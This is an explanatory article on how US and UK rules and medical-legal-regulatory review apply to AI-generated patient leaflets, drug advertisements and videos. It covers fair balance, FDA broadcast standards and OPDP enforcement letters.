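# Overseeing AI-generated patient education and health communication for accuracy and balance

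## What counts as AI-generated health content, and who is responsible for it

AI-generated health content is text, sound, images or video about a condition or treatment, made wholly or largely by a generative model. It includes a leaflet that a model drafted and a nurse corrected, a Spanish version that a model made from an English original, and a video in which no real person appears. Drug companies use these models to draft advertisements and scripts, and hospitals use them to write leaflets about tests and operations. Telehealth sellers, which arrange prescriptions and ship medicines through a website, use them to fill web pages and social media feeds, and independent video makers use them too. In the United States, most of the rules for this material are older than the tools, and they depend on who is speaking and why.

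### One paragraph, four speakers

In a hypothetical example, a language model writes this about a weekly injection for obesity: "In a year-long trial, adults who took the injection lost 14% of their body weight on average, against 3% for adults on a placebo. You take it once a week, at home." The figures are right, but the text omits the warning about inflammation of the pancreas on the drug's approved label.

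If the manufacturer posts the paragraph, it is a prescription drug advertisement and, as it stands, an unlawful one. *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a federal statute in the U.S. Code, requires the "manufacturer, packer, or distributor" of a prescription drug to include a true statement about side effects, effectiveness and contraindications (the circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug) in every advertisement it issues or causes someone else to issue. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this through its Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP). But the same clause bars the agency, except in extraordinary circumstances, from requiring its approval before an advertisement runs. The company only has to send OPDP a copy by the day of first use, according to Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers. The only check before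 publication is therefore usually the company's own medical-legal-regulatory (MLR) review, in which its reviewers approve or reject the piece.

If a hospital prints the paragraph in a leaflet for patients who are about to start the injection, the drug-advertising duties don't apply, because the hospital neither makes the drug nor speaks for the company that does. The missing warning is at least as dangerous, and perhaps more so, since these readers will take the drug. But it is now a fault in patient care, and the hospital and the clinicians who approved the leaflet are responsible for it under state law and professional rules. If the manufacturer supplied the leaflet, the advertising duties apply again. FDA's *Basics of Drug Ads* classes brochures that drug companies give out as "promotional labeling", which must come with the full prescribing information if it mentions a benefit.

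Responsibility is hardest to settle for telehealth sellers, which have long argued that drug-advertising law does not bind them. Foley & Lardner's *Telehealth Companies and Social Media Influencers May Face New FDA Laws* explains the argument and adds that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, thought the agency lacked authority over their advertising. The FDA has since acted anyway, sending a warning letter to the telehealth company Hims in September 2025. PBS's *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies for promoting unofficial weight-loss drug dupes* describes the letter as the agency's first attempt to police such platforms directly. The FDA announced 30 more letters to telehealth companies in March 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reported another 25 in June.

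Those letters concern compounded drugs, which a pharmacy prepares itself and which the FDA does not review before sale. The FDA has a stronger legal basis for acting here, because a separate clause of the misbranding statute makes a compounded drug misbranded if its advertising is "false or misleading in any particular", regardless of who advertises it. It is much harder for the FDA to act against a telehealth seller that advertises an approved brand-name drug and has no tie to its manufacturer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can still pursue such a seller for deception. It did so with NextMed, a telehealth weight-loss programme, over its pricing, customer reviews and weight-loss claims, as Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a Shot at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* (2025) describes.

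Medvi, one of the companies the FDA has warned, made heavy use of generative AI. It markets compounded weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs. Its founder told the New York Times that he had built the business with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Midjourney and Runway, while outside firms handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, reports that the FDA had sent Medvi a warning letter on February 20, 2026, six weeks before that profile appeared. The FDA charged Medvi with misbranding, as it would have charged a company that used human copywriters.

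An independent video maker who reads the paragraph to camera and takes no money from anyone who sells the drug answers to almost nobody. Chambers notes that the FDA does not regulate independent editorial content or patient forums, even when they drive demand for a drug. The FTC polices commercial claims, which do not include unpaid opinions.

If a manufacturer pays for a video, the video is the manufacturer's promotion, with all the duties that follow, and the FTC requires the video maker to disclose the payment. Chambers cites an FDA warning letter to Zarbee's, a supplement maker, as a sign that a company may also be responsible for a user's unpaid comment once the company has "liked" or shared it.

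Viewers and regulators cannot confirm which testimonials are paid because no rule requires companies to report what they pay influencers, as Generation Patient's *Sponsored Influencer Database* (2026) points out. The FDA also did not often act on the sponsored posts it could see. Bloomberg Law's *TikToker Drug Ads Spark Demands for FDA to Clarify Its Authority*, which predates the 2025 letters, counted 40 public letters from the agency's prescription drug office since 2017, seven of which dealt with sponsored posts on social platforms.

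A Senate bill would close part of this gap. According to *Durbin, Marshall Introduce Protecting Patients From Deceptive Drug Ads Act* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025), the bill provides for warning letters, then fines, for influencers and telehealth companies that profit from false or incomplete drug promotion. It would also require manufacturers to report what they pay influencers. In October 2026, Generation Patient was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

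These answers are the same whether a model or a person wrote the two sentences. Chambers states that promotional material made with AI tools must meet the same FDA standards as any other. It also points out the awkward result that a manufacturer's website is fully subject to OPDP oversight, while a chatbot that draws on the public prescribing information and describes the same drug in similar terms is not.

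The rules for health content depend on its purpose as well as on who publishes it. If a manufacturer publishes a page about obesity that neither names nor hints at a drug, the FDA treats it as a "help-seeking" advertisement and leaves it to the FTC. Once the page suggests a particular drug, FDA rules apply. A picture can also change which rules apply, and an image generator can easily add one that nobody requested. An advertisement that gives a drug's name but not its use needs no risk information, but the FDA warns that a drawing of lungs beside the name of an asthma drug implies what the drug does.

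Promotional content is material that promotes a medical product and is made by or for a seller, whatever its label or appearance. Patient education material is text, images or video meant to help patients understand a condition, test, treatment or self-care task. A drug company's "patient guide" can be both, and calling it educational does not remove the duties that apply to promotional content.

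### How a model writes a leaflet or makes a clip

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training, in which people or other models grade its answers, steers it towards clear and helpful prose. When someone requests, for example, a one-page leaflet on a blood thinner, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the leaflet is complete.

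Language models produce fluent text, but fluency is weak evidence of accuracy. "5 mg" and "50 mg" can each fit into a sentence about a dose, and no step in basic text generation compares the number with the drug's label. Researchers call a fluent statement with no basis in fact a hallucination. Many current tools search the web or work from a document that the user supplies, which helps a good deal, but the model can still misstate what the document says or omit a warning that the request didn't mention.

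Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 30 studies in which models wrote new leaflets, and most of those studies tested the simplest procedure, a single prompt. In one, ChatGPT wrote about eight common drugs, including insulin and the blood thinner apixaban. The researchers found its accuracy inconsistent and advised against using it for medication education. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

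Video tools work in several ways. A text-to-video model has learned from captioned clips how pictures go with words. It typically starts from random visual noise and refines it step by step into frames that match the request. An avatar tool turns a finished script into synthetic speech and animates the face of an avatar, a synthetic human presenter, so that the lips match the sound. The avatar may be invented or copied from a real person. Some products chain several steps together. *AI-generated videos in medical science popularization and education* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one sequence in which software turns a text into a script, divides the script into shots, generates each shot and splices the results.

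Most medical errors in avatar videos come from the script, which the avatar reads while looking like a calm doctor. Text-to-video tools can also introduce errors in the images, even when the narration is accurate. In one study that Ma and colleagues include, three tools made videos for surgical patients with accurate narration and sharp images, but the images were medically inaccurate, which a reviewer who read only the script would have missed.

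Still images have the same weakness. On a web page under the Medvi name, Futurism found AI-generated images of a doctor and a medicine bottle whose label told patients to "take on table by mouth twice daily". Futurism asked Medvi whether it operated the page and got no answer.

### Accuracy, balance and substantiation

When people ask whether AI-written health content is "accurate", they often have two other properties in mind as well. A text can have one of the three but lack another.

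Accuracy means that each statement agrees with the evidence and, for a drug, with its approved label. The paragraph would be inaccurate if the model had written that patients on the invented injection lost 41% of their body weight, rather than the 14% found in the trial.

Balance means that the text presents benefits and risks in fair proportion. The original paragraph, with the correct 14%, is accurate but unbalanced because it doesn't mention the risk to the pancreas. For prescription drug advertising, the law calls this requirement fair balance. It covers presentation as well as content, so an advertisement with a warning in tiny type under a large headline can fail it. Leaflets can also err in the other direction by listing many side effects without saying how likely the drug is to help.

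One-sided drug promotion predates generative AI. Chambers describes a 2024 review, cited by the FDA, of drug companies' social media posts. All of the posts highlighted benefits, and 33% mentioned potential harms.

Substantiation means having the kind and strength of evidence a claim requires before making it. Suppose the model adds that the injection "works faster than any other". If the company has no study that compares the drugs, it should not make that claim, even if it is true. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* requires advertisers to have support before an advertisement appears, and for health claims that generally means "competent and reliable scientific evidence". A language model can produce such a comparison by setting the results of two separate trials side by side, but Chambers notes that the FDA does not usually accept a claim of superiority on that basis.

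Accuracy, balance and substantiation each need a different check. A reviewer can test accuracy by comparing each sentence with a source. Balance is harder to check because the reviewer has to know what information readers need in order to notice that it is missing. Checking substantiation requires the company's files, because the text alone doesn't show whether the company has evidence for its claims.

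### Who oversees what

The FDA and the FTC divide responsibility partly through a joint memorandum, which gives the FDA the lead on prescription drug advertising and the FTC the lead on non-prescription drug advertising. The table lists the main overseer for each kind of content.

| Content | Main US overseer | What can trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug promotion by or for the manufacturer, packer or distributor | FDA, through OPDP | Missing or minimised risks, unapproved uses, unsupported claims |
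| Most other health advertising, including non-prescription drugs, supplements and disease-awareness advertisements that name no drug | FTC | Deceptive claims or omissions, claims without prior evidence |
| Telehealth sellers' promotion | FDA for compounded drugs, FTC for deception; the FDA's wider authority is in dispute | False or misleading claims |
| Leaflets and advice from clinicians | States and professional boards | Unsafe or unprofessional practice |
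| Videos and posts by independent creators with no paid tie to a seller | Almost nobody | Little, unless a commercial tie comes to light |

State consumer protection laws also prohibit false advertising, and competitors can sue over it under the federal Lanham Act. Chambers reports that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs are using consumer law more where they think federal enforcement falls short. A campaign that satisfies the FDA can therefore still be challenged in state court.

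Much of this system exists because the United States lets companies advertise prescription drugs to the public. New Zealand is the only other developed country that freely allows this, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. The United Kingdom prohibits such advertising, so the manufacturer's paragraph would be unlawful there even if it included every risk. European Union law requires member states to prohibit it too, though a company may still publish information about a disease if it doesn't refer, even indirectly, to a medicine.

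## How medical, legal and regulatory review works

Suppose the manufacturer of the weekly obesity injection wants a four-page leaflet for patients about to start treatment. The leaflet is promotional, so most drug companies would put it through MLR review before any patient received it. Companies arrange the review in different ways. In *Promotional Review Best Practices*, a set of slides for the industry, Lawson and Lutsky recommend a written procedure that names the reviewers, gives each a role and specifies who decides when they disagree.

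### The draft and its references

The marketing team begins with a brief that sets out the audience, the main messages and where patients will get the leaflet. A writer, often at an outside agency, works from the brief and the drug's approved label. Defining the audience first should keep the writer from addressing the wrong people. If the FDA approved the drug for adults with obesity, a draft that invites anyone who wants to lose a few pounds promotes an unapproved use, even if its figures are accurate.

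The writer then annotates the draft, linking each claim to its evidence. According to FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic and Non-Electronic Format* (2022), each link should identify the page and lines of the prescribing information, or the page and paragraph of another reference. The sentence about losing 14% of body weight would point to a few lines in the label's account of the trial. Reviewers receive the annotated draft with the marked-up references.

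Annotation exposes claims that have no source but not omissions, because a missing warning about the pancreas leaves no sentence to annotate. To catch omissions, someone has to start with the label and check whether its warnings appear in the leaflet.

Some companies shorten this stage with a claims library, a store of approved sentences with their references attached. Lawson and Lutsky advise reviewers to agree on the core claims for a drug early, so they don't repeat the same argument over every new piece.

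### Three reviewers read the leaflet

The medical reviewer compares the annotated draft with the label and the trial reports. Lawson and Lutsky expect this reviewer to confirm that statements match the trial results, that the references are well-controlled clinical studies and that the pictures are medically accurate. Suppose the draft reads "most patients lost 14% of their body weight". The reference is genuine and reports 14%, but as an average, and perhaps fewer than half of the patients lost that much. The reviewer sends the sentence back with a correction.

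The legal reviewer reads the same draft for anything that could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution, including misleading comparisons with other drugs, photographs the company has no right to use, and offers that break laws the FDA does not enforce. A promise of a free month of treatment, for example, may be medically harmless but still raise a problem under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to offer something of value to induce purchases that federal health programmes pay for. The reviewer lists the required changes and sometimes suggests safer wording.

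The regulatory reviewer checks the draft against FDA rules and the current label. A leaflet that lists risks only on the back page would fail the fair balance check. This reviewer also tells the others about label changes and recent FDA enforcement letters, which should stop the company from approving a leaflet based on an outdated label. Once the leaflet passes, the regulatory reviewer prepares the package for the FDA.

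These jobs overlap. In Lawson and Lutsky's lists, all three reviewers must make sure the piece is not false or misleading, and both the legal and the regulatory reviewer check the balance of risks and benefits. A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, but each may also assume that a colleague has already checked.

### Revision, release and withdrawal

The comments go back to the marketing team, the writer revises the leaflet and the reviewers read it again. Lawson and Lutsky treat conflict as normal at this stage, since marketing staff want the most persuasive leaflet and the reviewers want a safe one. If the two sides cannot agree, senior managers decide.

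In each new round, reviewers also have to catch errors that the last edits introduced. Adding a paragraph about the pancreas may push the storage instructions off the page, or separate a claim from the qualification that made it true. Reviewers who check only whether the writer addressed their comments will miss these errors.

The reviewers then check and approve the final version, laid out as patients will see it. This step should catch production errors, such as a warning that the designer cut to make room for a picture. The approved file is locked and has an identification code and, in many companies, an expiry date.

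The company must send OPDP a copy of the leaflet with Form FDA 2253 on the day it first hands the leaflet out. The FDA (2021) asks companies to list each piece on its own line of the form, with its identification code, audience and date of first use. The company also attaches the drug's current label. The FDA encourages but does not require an annotated copy of the leaflet, so it may receive no record of which evidence supports which sentence.

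A company files Form 2253 to notify the FDA of promotional material, but does not wait for a reply before releasing it. The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) can examine the material later, if it has time, so errors are not caught by the filing before release.

The leaflet stays in use until it expires, the company replaces it or the label changes. When the FDA adds safety information to a label, the company can write to the agency to confirm that it will promptly revise all its promotional material for the drug. The company then has to find every copy and variant, including the Spanish version and the file on a clinic's website.

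An FDA objection leads to a similar search. The FDA (2024) sent the drug company AbbVie an untitled letter, which is a less serious violation notice than a warning letter, about a television advertisement for its migraine drug Ubrelvy. The agency gave AbbVie 15 working days to list all Ubrelvy promotional materials that contained similar claims, with their Form 2253 filing dates, and to explain how it would stop using them. A company needs good records to answer such a letter properly.

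### What US law requires

No general federal rule requires a drug company to run an MLR review. The company is legally responsible for the finished leaflet but can choose how to check it. The main exception is for companies that sign corporate integrity agreements with the government to settle fraud cases, because these agreements often commit them to a set review process. Lawson and Lutsky list such agreements among the possible consequences of poor review, along with fines and warning letters.

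According to FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency may require advance approval of material in rare cases, such as a compliance action against a company.

Drugs with accelerated approval have a stricter timetable. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has confirmed that patients live longer or feel better. While the FDA is still reviewing the drug, the manufacturer must submit the promotional material it plans to use in the first 120 days on the market. After that, it must submit each new piece at least 30 days before use. eCFR's *Promotional materials*, the regulation for biological products such as vaccines and antibodies, sets the same periods. The manufacturer does not need the FDA's consent to use the material, and the FDA's guidance allows for companies that go ahead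 after 30 days without waiting for comments.

Congress also gave the FDA the power to review television drug advertisements before broadcast, but the agency has hardly used it. Under the U.S. Code's *Prereview of television advertisements*, the FDA may require a company to submit an advertisement 45 days before it airs, as a script, storyboard, rough cut or completed video. Snow and Levy (2026), in *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads*, report that the agency never proposed a rule to implement this power, and that its 2012 draft guidance on the subject is no longer on its website. In March 2026, Senators Dick Durbin and Roger Marshall urged the FDA to start using the power. Even if it did, the agency could require changes only to certain disclosures, such as those about serious risks.

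Companies can ask OPDP for comments on a draft. For a newly launched drug, a patient brochure of up to 12 pages is among the materials that OPDP reviews first. OPDP spends five business days checking that the submission is complete and then aims to respond within 45 calendar days. It generally refuses to comment on material that is already in use, so a company that wants advice has to wait for the response before using the brochure.

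### The British signatory

In the United Kingdom, the code of practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry requires one named person to certify the leaflet. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) administers the code. According to the PMCPA's *Publications*, the 2024 edition was still current in August 2026.

Clause 8 of the code (ABPI, 2024) requires a registered doctor or a UK-registered pharmacist to examine promotional material before the company issues it. The material must be in its final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made". A dentist may examine material for dental products. The signatory cannot be the person who developed the material. The company must give the signatory's name and qualifications in advance to the PMCPA and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK medicines regulator.

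The same clause covers educational material for patients, even when a company does not intend it as promotion. If the company certifies a leaflet as an electronic file and then prints it, a qualified person must check the printed copy against the file before anyone uses it. The company must have the leaflet recertified at least every two years while it is in use, and keep the certificate for at least three years after the leaflet was last used.

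According to the FDA's instructions, the person who signs Form 2253 in the United States answers questions about the filing. The British signatory certifies a personal belief that the material complies with the code, which makes it harder to spread responsibility across a committee. However, the code is self-regulatory, and a signature doesn't prove that the signatory read the material carefully.

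The PMCPA (2025) advises companies that they cannot meet the certification requirement solely by using AI, so software cannot replace the signatory. It adds that its panel may examine how a company governs its AI tools when considering a complaint.

### How long review takes and what it finds

The available figures on speed come from Veeva, a vendor whose software drug companies use to run MLR review. Veeva's *Building the Future of MLR with AI* puts the global average approval time at 21 days, and reports that this has stayed constant as the amount of content has grown. Work before the review adds between 5 and 150 days per piece. Veeva sells an AI tool for that earlier stage, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the stage is slow. The 21-day average also doesn't separate reading time from waiting time, and a leaflet may spend most of that period in a queue.

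Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at ten drug companies. Reviewers made up 39%, and the others created content, submitted it or coordinated the process. Of the 101, 65 answered a question about which faults they most often spent time correcting.

| Fault | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims or missing references | 82% |
| Labelling or annotation errors | 49% |
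| Spelling, grammar or punctuation errors | 42% |
| Formatting or layout inconsistencies | 35% |
| Incomplete or incorrect important safety information (the summary of a drug's main risks) | 31% |

Members of a Veeva focus group on AI surveyed their own colleagues, so the sample may not represent the industry. The survey also covers only faults that somebody noticed and spent time correcting. Lack of fair balance came up only among the "other" answers, which may mean that it is uncommon or that the list did not offer it as a choice.

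### Where a generative tool enters

A company can use a generative model at almost any step before approval, and the reviewer's task changes with the step.

A human medical writer normally reads the references before writing, but when a model writes the first draft, someone may look for references to fit sentences it has already produced. The annotated draft looks the same either way, but in the second case a linked page from a real trial report may cover the same subject as the sentence without supporting it. The reviewer has to open each reference and can't ask the writer why a sentence is there.

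When the company asks a model to turn the approved leaflet into a short web page, reviewers may want to read only what has changed, because they have already read the original. In pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review leveraging AI*, the consultant Smita Kurne proposes that software score how similar a new piece is to approved material, to help decide how much review it needs. She would keep a shortened human review for adapted content. But a similarity score measures how much of the text changed, not how much the change matters. If the model cuts "call your doctor at once if you have severe stomach pain" to "you may have stomach pain", the patient is no longer told to call a doctor, but the score will hardly change.

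Reviewers may not be able to read a translated leaflet. Kurne suggests that a translated copy with no other changes could go straight to approval if an automated check finds no errors. That would save a great deal of time, but no person would read the translation before patients get it. When a company seeks comments on a foreign-language television advertisement, the FDA asks for a signed statement from the translator that the official translation is accurate. A model cannot take that responsibility, so a person who knows both languages well has to check the text and sign.

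A reviewer reading a storyboard, a series of pictures with narration and directions, has to imagine the video. An image generator can make the pictures look finished, and reviewers may then feel that they have seen the video itself. But a few still pictures cannot show how fast the scenes pass or whether cheerful music distracts from the list of side effects.

### Why an approved script does not approve the video

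The Ubrelvy case shows how much an advertisement can change between its written text and the finished video. In AbbVie's 30-second advertisement, the tennis player Serena Williams has a migraine in a dressing room before a talk show, takes a deep breath and shields her eyes from the lights. The Ubrelvy logo appears, and she walks down a blue path looking relaxed while she claims in a voiceover that one dose "works fast to eliminate migraine pain". Soon afterwards she smiles and waves to an audience.

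The storyboard set the first scene in the afternoon and the later one in the evening, but the finished advertisement gave viewers no sign that hours had passed. The FDA noted in a footnote to its letter that the audience could not see the storyboard's directions. It concluded that the before-and-after scenes, together with the spoken claim, misleadingly suggested that the drug worked faster than the trials had shown. In those trials, 19% to 22% of patients were free of pain two hours after a dose, compared with 12% to 14% on a placebo. A line of small text, "Some people had pain freedom within 2 hours", did not correct the impression.

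Snow and Levy cite the case as evidence that advance review can miss a misleading advertisement. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the letter describes a storyboard that AbbVie filed with the finished video, not one that the FDA had cleared beforehand. The case does show that a reviewer could have read "in the evening", accepted the timing and been wrong about the film. Wicks and Levy (2024), in *OPDP Says TV Ad is Out of Bounds with Fourth Untitled Letter*, draw the same lesson for company reviewers and add that quick movements and competing sound can also determine whether an advertisement complies.

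AbbVie made its advertisement with a real performer. A video model widens the gap between the script and the finished video because it has to generate every detail the script leaves out, such as the patient's apparent age, the size of the needle and the injection site. If the script for the obesity injection reads "she takes her weekly dose", a reviewer can approve those words without knowing that the video will show her injecting through her sleeve. Rerunning the same request will usually produce a different clip. Reviewers therefore need to watch the exact file that patients will see, with the sound on, before approving it, and review it again after any change.

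The British code partly accounts for this by requiring certification of the final form of audiovisual material and a written transcript that includes any graphs and tables shown on screen. The transcript helps with complaints, but a transcript of the Ubrelvy advertisement would not have shown the missing hours.

Reviewers have worked from storyboards instead of films partly because changing a finished advertisement is expensive, as Snow and Levy point out. AI-generated video should weaken this reason, since a company can remake a scene without hiring the actors again. The company could then afford to show the whole film at every round of review, if the reviewers have time to watch it.

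### What the process takes for granted

MLR review is based on the assumption that an asset stays the same after approval, which already fits websites poorly. In slides for companies, the FDA (2019) explained that a company must submit a whole website before first use, only the changed page if it revises a single page, and the whole site again after substantial changes. Signatories cannot certify every possible combination of content on a website that changes for each visitor, and the British code allows for this. Each part must comply with the code when it stands alone, and the signatory must consider the context in which it will appear. This works while the parts are fixed, but if a model writes new sentences for each visitor, the signatory has no fixed parts to examine.

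Even fixed pieces can cause problems when combined. In December 2021, the FDA objected to two television advertisements for Eli Lilly's migraine drug Emgality because they left out risk information. Lilly replied that it had meant them to run as part of a sequence. *OPDP, Lilly Come to Terms Over TV Ads for Migraine Drug* (Coalition for Healthcare Communication, 2022) describes the sequence as a segment about migraine, a reminder that named the drug, and a full advertisement that included the drug's use and risks. In its closing letter, the FDA noted that Lilly had filed the second and third parts separately, without saying they belonged together, and had never submitted the complete broadcast. Software that assembles web pages or videos from approved parts could repeat this mistake many times a day.

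The process also depends on the number of assets being limited. Reviewers must read each one, and each needs its own identification code and line on Form 2253. Someone must also be able to find it again when the label changes. A model can make a variant in seconds, but that doesn't make these steps any faster.

Finally, reviewers assume that they can trace each claim to a source. A language model usually cannot identify which training documents led to a particular sentence, and it may supply a reference that doesn't support the claim when asked for one. Even if the company gives the model the label and the trial reports and requires it to cite a passage for each statement, the medical reviewer still has to read the passage to check that it supports the statement.

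## Fair-balance rules applied to generated text and video

The FDA's main regulation on prescription drug advertising, 21 CFR 202.1, requires advertisements to have fair balance. A medical reviewer who only traces each sentence to its source can therefore approve an unlawful advertisement.

### What 21 CFR 202.1 requires

*Prescription-drug advertisements*, on OMB.report, reproduces the fair-balance clause. An advertisement breaches this clause if it covers a drug's effectiveness in "greater scope, depth, or detail" than the law requires and doesn't offset this with a fair account of side effects and contraindications. If a model writes five paragraphs about weight loss on an obesity injection, adding one line about risks to the pancreas may therefore not be enough. The regulation also covers how prominent and readable the two kinds of information are relative to each other, including typography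 and white space, so a tool that lays out web pages automatically could upset the balance without changing the text.

OPDP objected to two written pieces on these grounds in spring 2026. Covington & Burling, a law firm that summarises the office's letters every quarter, reports that the home page for Lucemyra, an opioid withdrawal drug, displayed benefit claims openly but showed side effects only when visitors clicked a heading. A patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys claimed that "most side effects will resolve over time", although some can be fatal. The brochure also advised pregnant readers to tell their doctor but omitted that the drug can harm a fetus. A language model asked for a reassuring tone could easily write either passage in the brochure.

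A brochure like this must come with the full prescribing information, but an advertisement instead needs a "brief summary" of effectiveness, side effects and contraindications, as FDA's *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024) explains. Despite its name, the brief summary in a print advertisement generally covers each kind of risk on the approved label, and for many drugs it fills several pages.

Companies that advertise on radio or television have a shorter option. Under the clause reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database, a broadcast advertisement must include a major statement, which is an account of the drug's main side effects and contraindications. It must also contain the brief summary, unless the company makes "adequate provision" for people to get the full labelling. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*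 (2026), companies can do this by referring viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a current print advertisement and a healthcare provider. ("DTC" means direct-to-consumer.)

The broadcast clause also mentions telephone systems, so an automated call in which a synthetic voice promotes the injection would seem to need a major statement too.

### One generated minute and five standards

In 2007, Congress required companies to present the major statement of a drug's risks in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) implements this requirement with five standards, which companies had until November 20, 2024 to meet. The standards apply to consumer advertisements in television or radio format that give a drug's name and use. They cover how companies present the risks but don't change the content of the major statement.

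Many generated clips will run online, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Final Rule Tightening Certain Requirements for DTC TV and Radio* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether "television format" included internet and social media video. OPDP has since acted as though the term can include online video. In April 2026, the office objected that a YouTube video for the prostate cancer drug Nubeqa did not give the major statement in speech and text at the same time, as one of the five standards requires.

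Suppose the manufacturer of the obesity injection uses a video tool to make a 60-second clip. An avatar of a woman in her forties talks about the trial results for 35 seconds while she shops, cooks and dances at a wedding. The major statement fills the other 25 seconds.

The major statement has to be worded plainly. In its guidance on the rule, FDA tells companies to avoid medical jargon and language vague enough to be interpreted in different ways, but it sets no reading grade. "Inflammation of the pancreas, which can be severe" would probably pass, while "digestive issues" would probably be too vague. Language models are good at simplifying text, so the greater danger is that they leave out how severe a risk is. The Nubeqa video warned plainly of "heart disease and seizure", but OPDP objected because it left out two points from the approved patient information. Some people died of blocked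 heart arteries, and patients are told to avoid activities in which a sudden loss of consciousness could cause serious harm.

Spoken risk information must be at least as easy to understand as the rest of the soundtrack in volume, articulation and pacing. If an avatar speaks 85 words in the first 35 seconds and then 100 words of risk information in the last 25, the pace rises from about 146 words a minute to 240. The company would struggle to argue that viewers can follow the risks as easily as the benefits. A video tool that has to fit a fixed script into a fixed length may speed up the voice without being instructed to. Synthetic voices can also mispronounce drug names and medical terms, and someone who only reads the script won't notice.

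Viewers must see the risks in writing while they hear them. The screen can show a full transcript or only the key terms, but the words must match the speech exactly. If the avatar says "inflammation of the pancreas" and the caption reads "pancreatitis", the clip doesn't meet the requirement, even though the two mean the same thing. Captioning tools that shorten or rephrase speech can therefore break this rule. The FDA considers the text to be displayed long enough if it appears when the matching speech starts and disappears at about the time the speech ends.

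That text must also be easy to read. The FDA judges its size, style, contrast and placement together, and does not prescribe a particular font, size or colour. White letters that are legible over a dark kitchen may become unreadable when the scene cuts to a white wedding dress. Cropping the video for a phone can also cut off part of a line that was readable on a television.

Finally, the pictures and sound that accompany the major statement must not be likely to interfere with viewers' understanding of it. The guidance says that even upbeat music and amusing drawings may be acceptable during the major statement, but OPDP's letters are much stricter. OPDP objected to embracing relatives in a television advertisement for Brukinsa, a leukaemia drug, and to music and repeated scene changes in one for Vonjo, a bone marrow cancer drug, according to Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion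 Enforcement Activities Update* (2026). King & Spalding's *Prescription Drugs and Biologics 2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters* lists a similar objection from September 2025 to an advertisement for the asthma drug Fasenra. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* notes that some companies received a letter for distracting visuals alone. An avatar in a generated video should therefore probably not make distracting movements while the voice states the drug's risks.

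A reviewer who has only the script can settle some of this.

| Standard | What the script can settle | What needs the finished clip |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Nearly everything | Whether the voice speaks the approved words |
| Understandable speech | A rough pace, from word counts and timings | Volume, articulation and actual pace |
| Risks spoken and shown together | Whether the planned captions match the speech | Whether the captions appear and disappear on time |
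| Legible text | Almost nothing | Size, style, contrast and placement in every scene |
| No interference | Scenes or music that are plainly unsuitable | The combined effect of cuts, gestures, pictures and sound |

Software could measure some of the items in the last column, such as speaking pace and caption timing, but whether a scene distracts viewers is a matter of judgement.

A clip can meet all five standards and still present a drug's risks badly. In a television advertisement for the bladder cancer drug Anktiva, the risk information appeared after the screen faded to black, which OPDP described as a signal that the presentation was over. Two videos for Photofrin, another cancer drug, used large text and colourful animation for the benefits, then showed serious warnings in small, still text for about five seconds at the end. The videos were for doctors, so the consumer standards did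 not apply, but OPDP still objected that the risks were less prominent and readable than the benefits. Video templates often end with a screen of small print, and a company that uses one for a drug could repeat the fault in every variant.

### When the pictures make the claim

Net impression is what a reasonable viewer takes from the whole piece, and it can mislead even when each sentence is true. OPDP can use it to treat a picture as a claim. AGG (2026), a law firm's commentary on one of the office's letters, adds that OPDP regards on-screen text as secondary context that does not correct a misleading picture.

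The two Vyvgart Hytrulo letters of January 2026 resemble the case of the obesity injection because patients can inject this drug themselves. In one advertisement, a man walked with his family at the top of a mountain range and said, "It's travel ready, and can go where I go." OPDP objected that the words and scenery made the injection look easy to give on a trip. Under the approved instructions, patients let the drug warm up for 30 minutes on a clean, flat surface, gather supplies that include a safety needle and a sharps container, wash their hands and inject into the abdomen. A small line of text on the screen referred viewers to those instructions, but OPDP did not think it corrected the impression.

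In the Brukinsa advertisement, an older man looked confused by questions about his chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), then rode a gondola up a mountain and smiled at the view with his family. The voiceover called the drug "the CLL treatment that keeps you in control". OPDP read the scene as a promise that patients could travel far or for long periods. It pointed out that the risk of side effects is highest when patients start the drug or change the dose, and that they need regular appointments. The company could have defended "in control" as a loose phrase, but the gondola scene made it a specific claim about travel.

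The advertisement for Neffy, an epinephrine nasal spray for severe allergic reactions, made claims such as "Goodbye, needle fear" and showed people taking the spray out of its blister pack and putting it in bags and a pocket. According to the patient information, the spray should stay in the pack until use. Each device works only once, so one that goes off or breaks in a pocket could leave a patient without treatment in an emergency. Checking the voiceover would not catch this fault.

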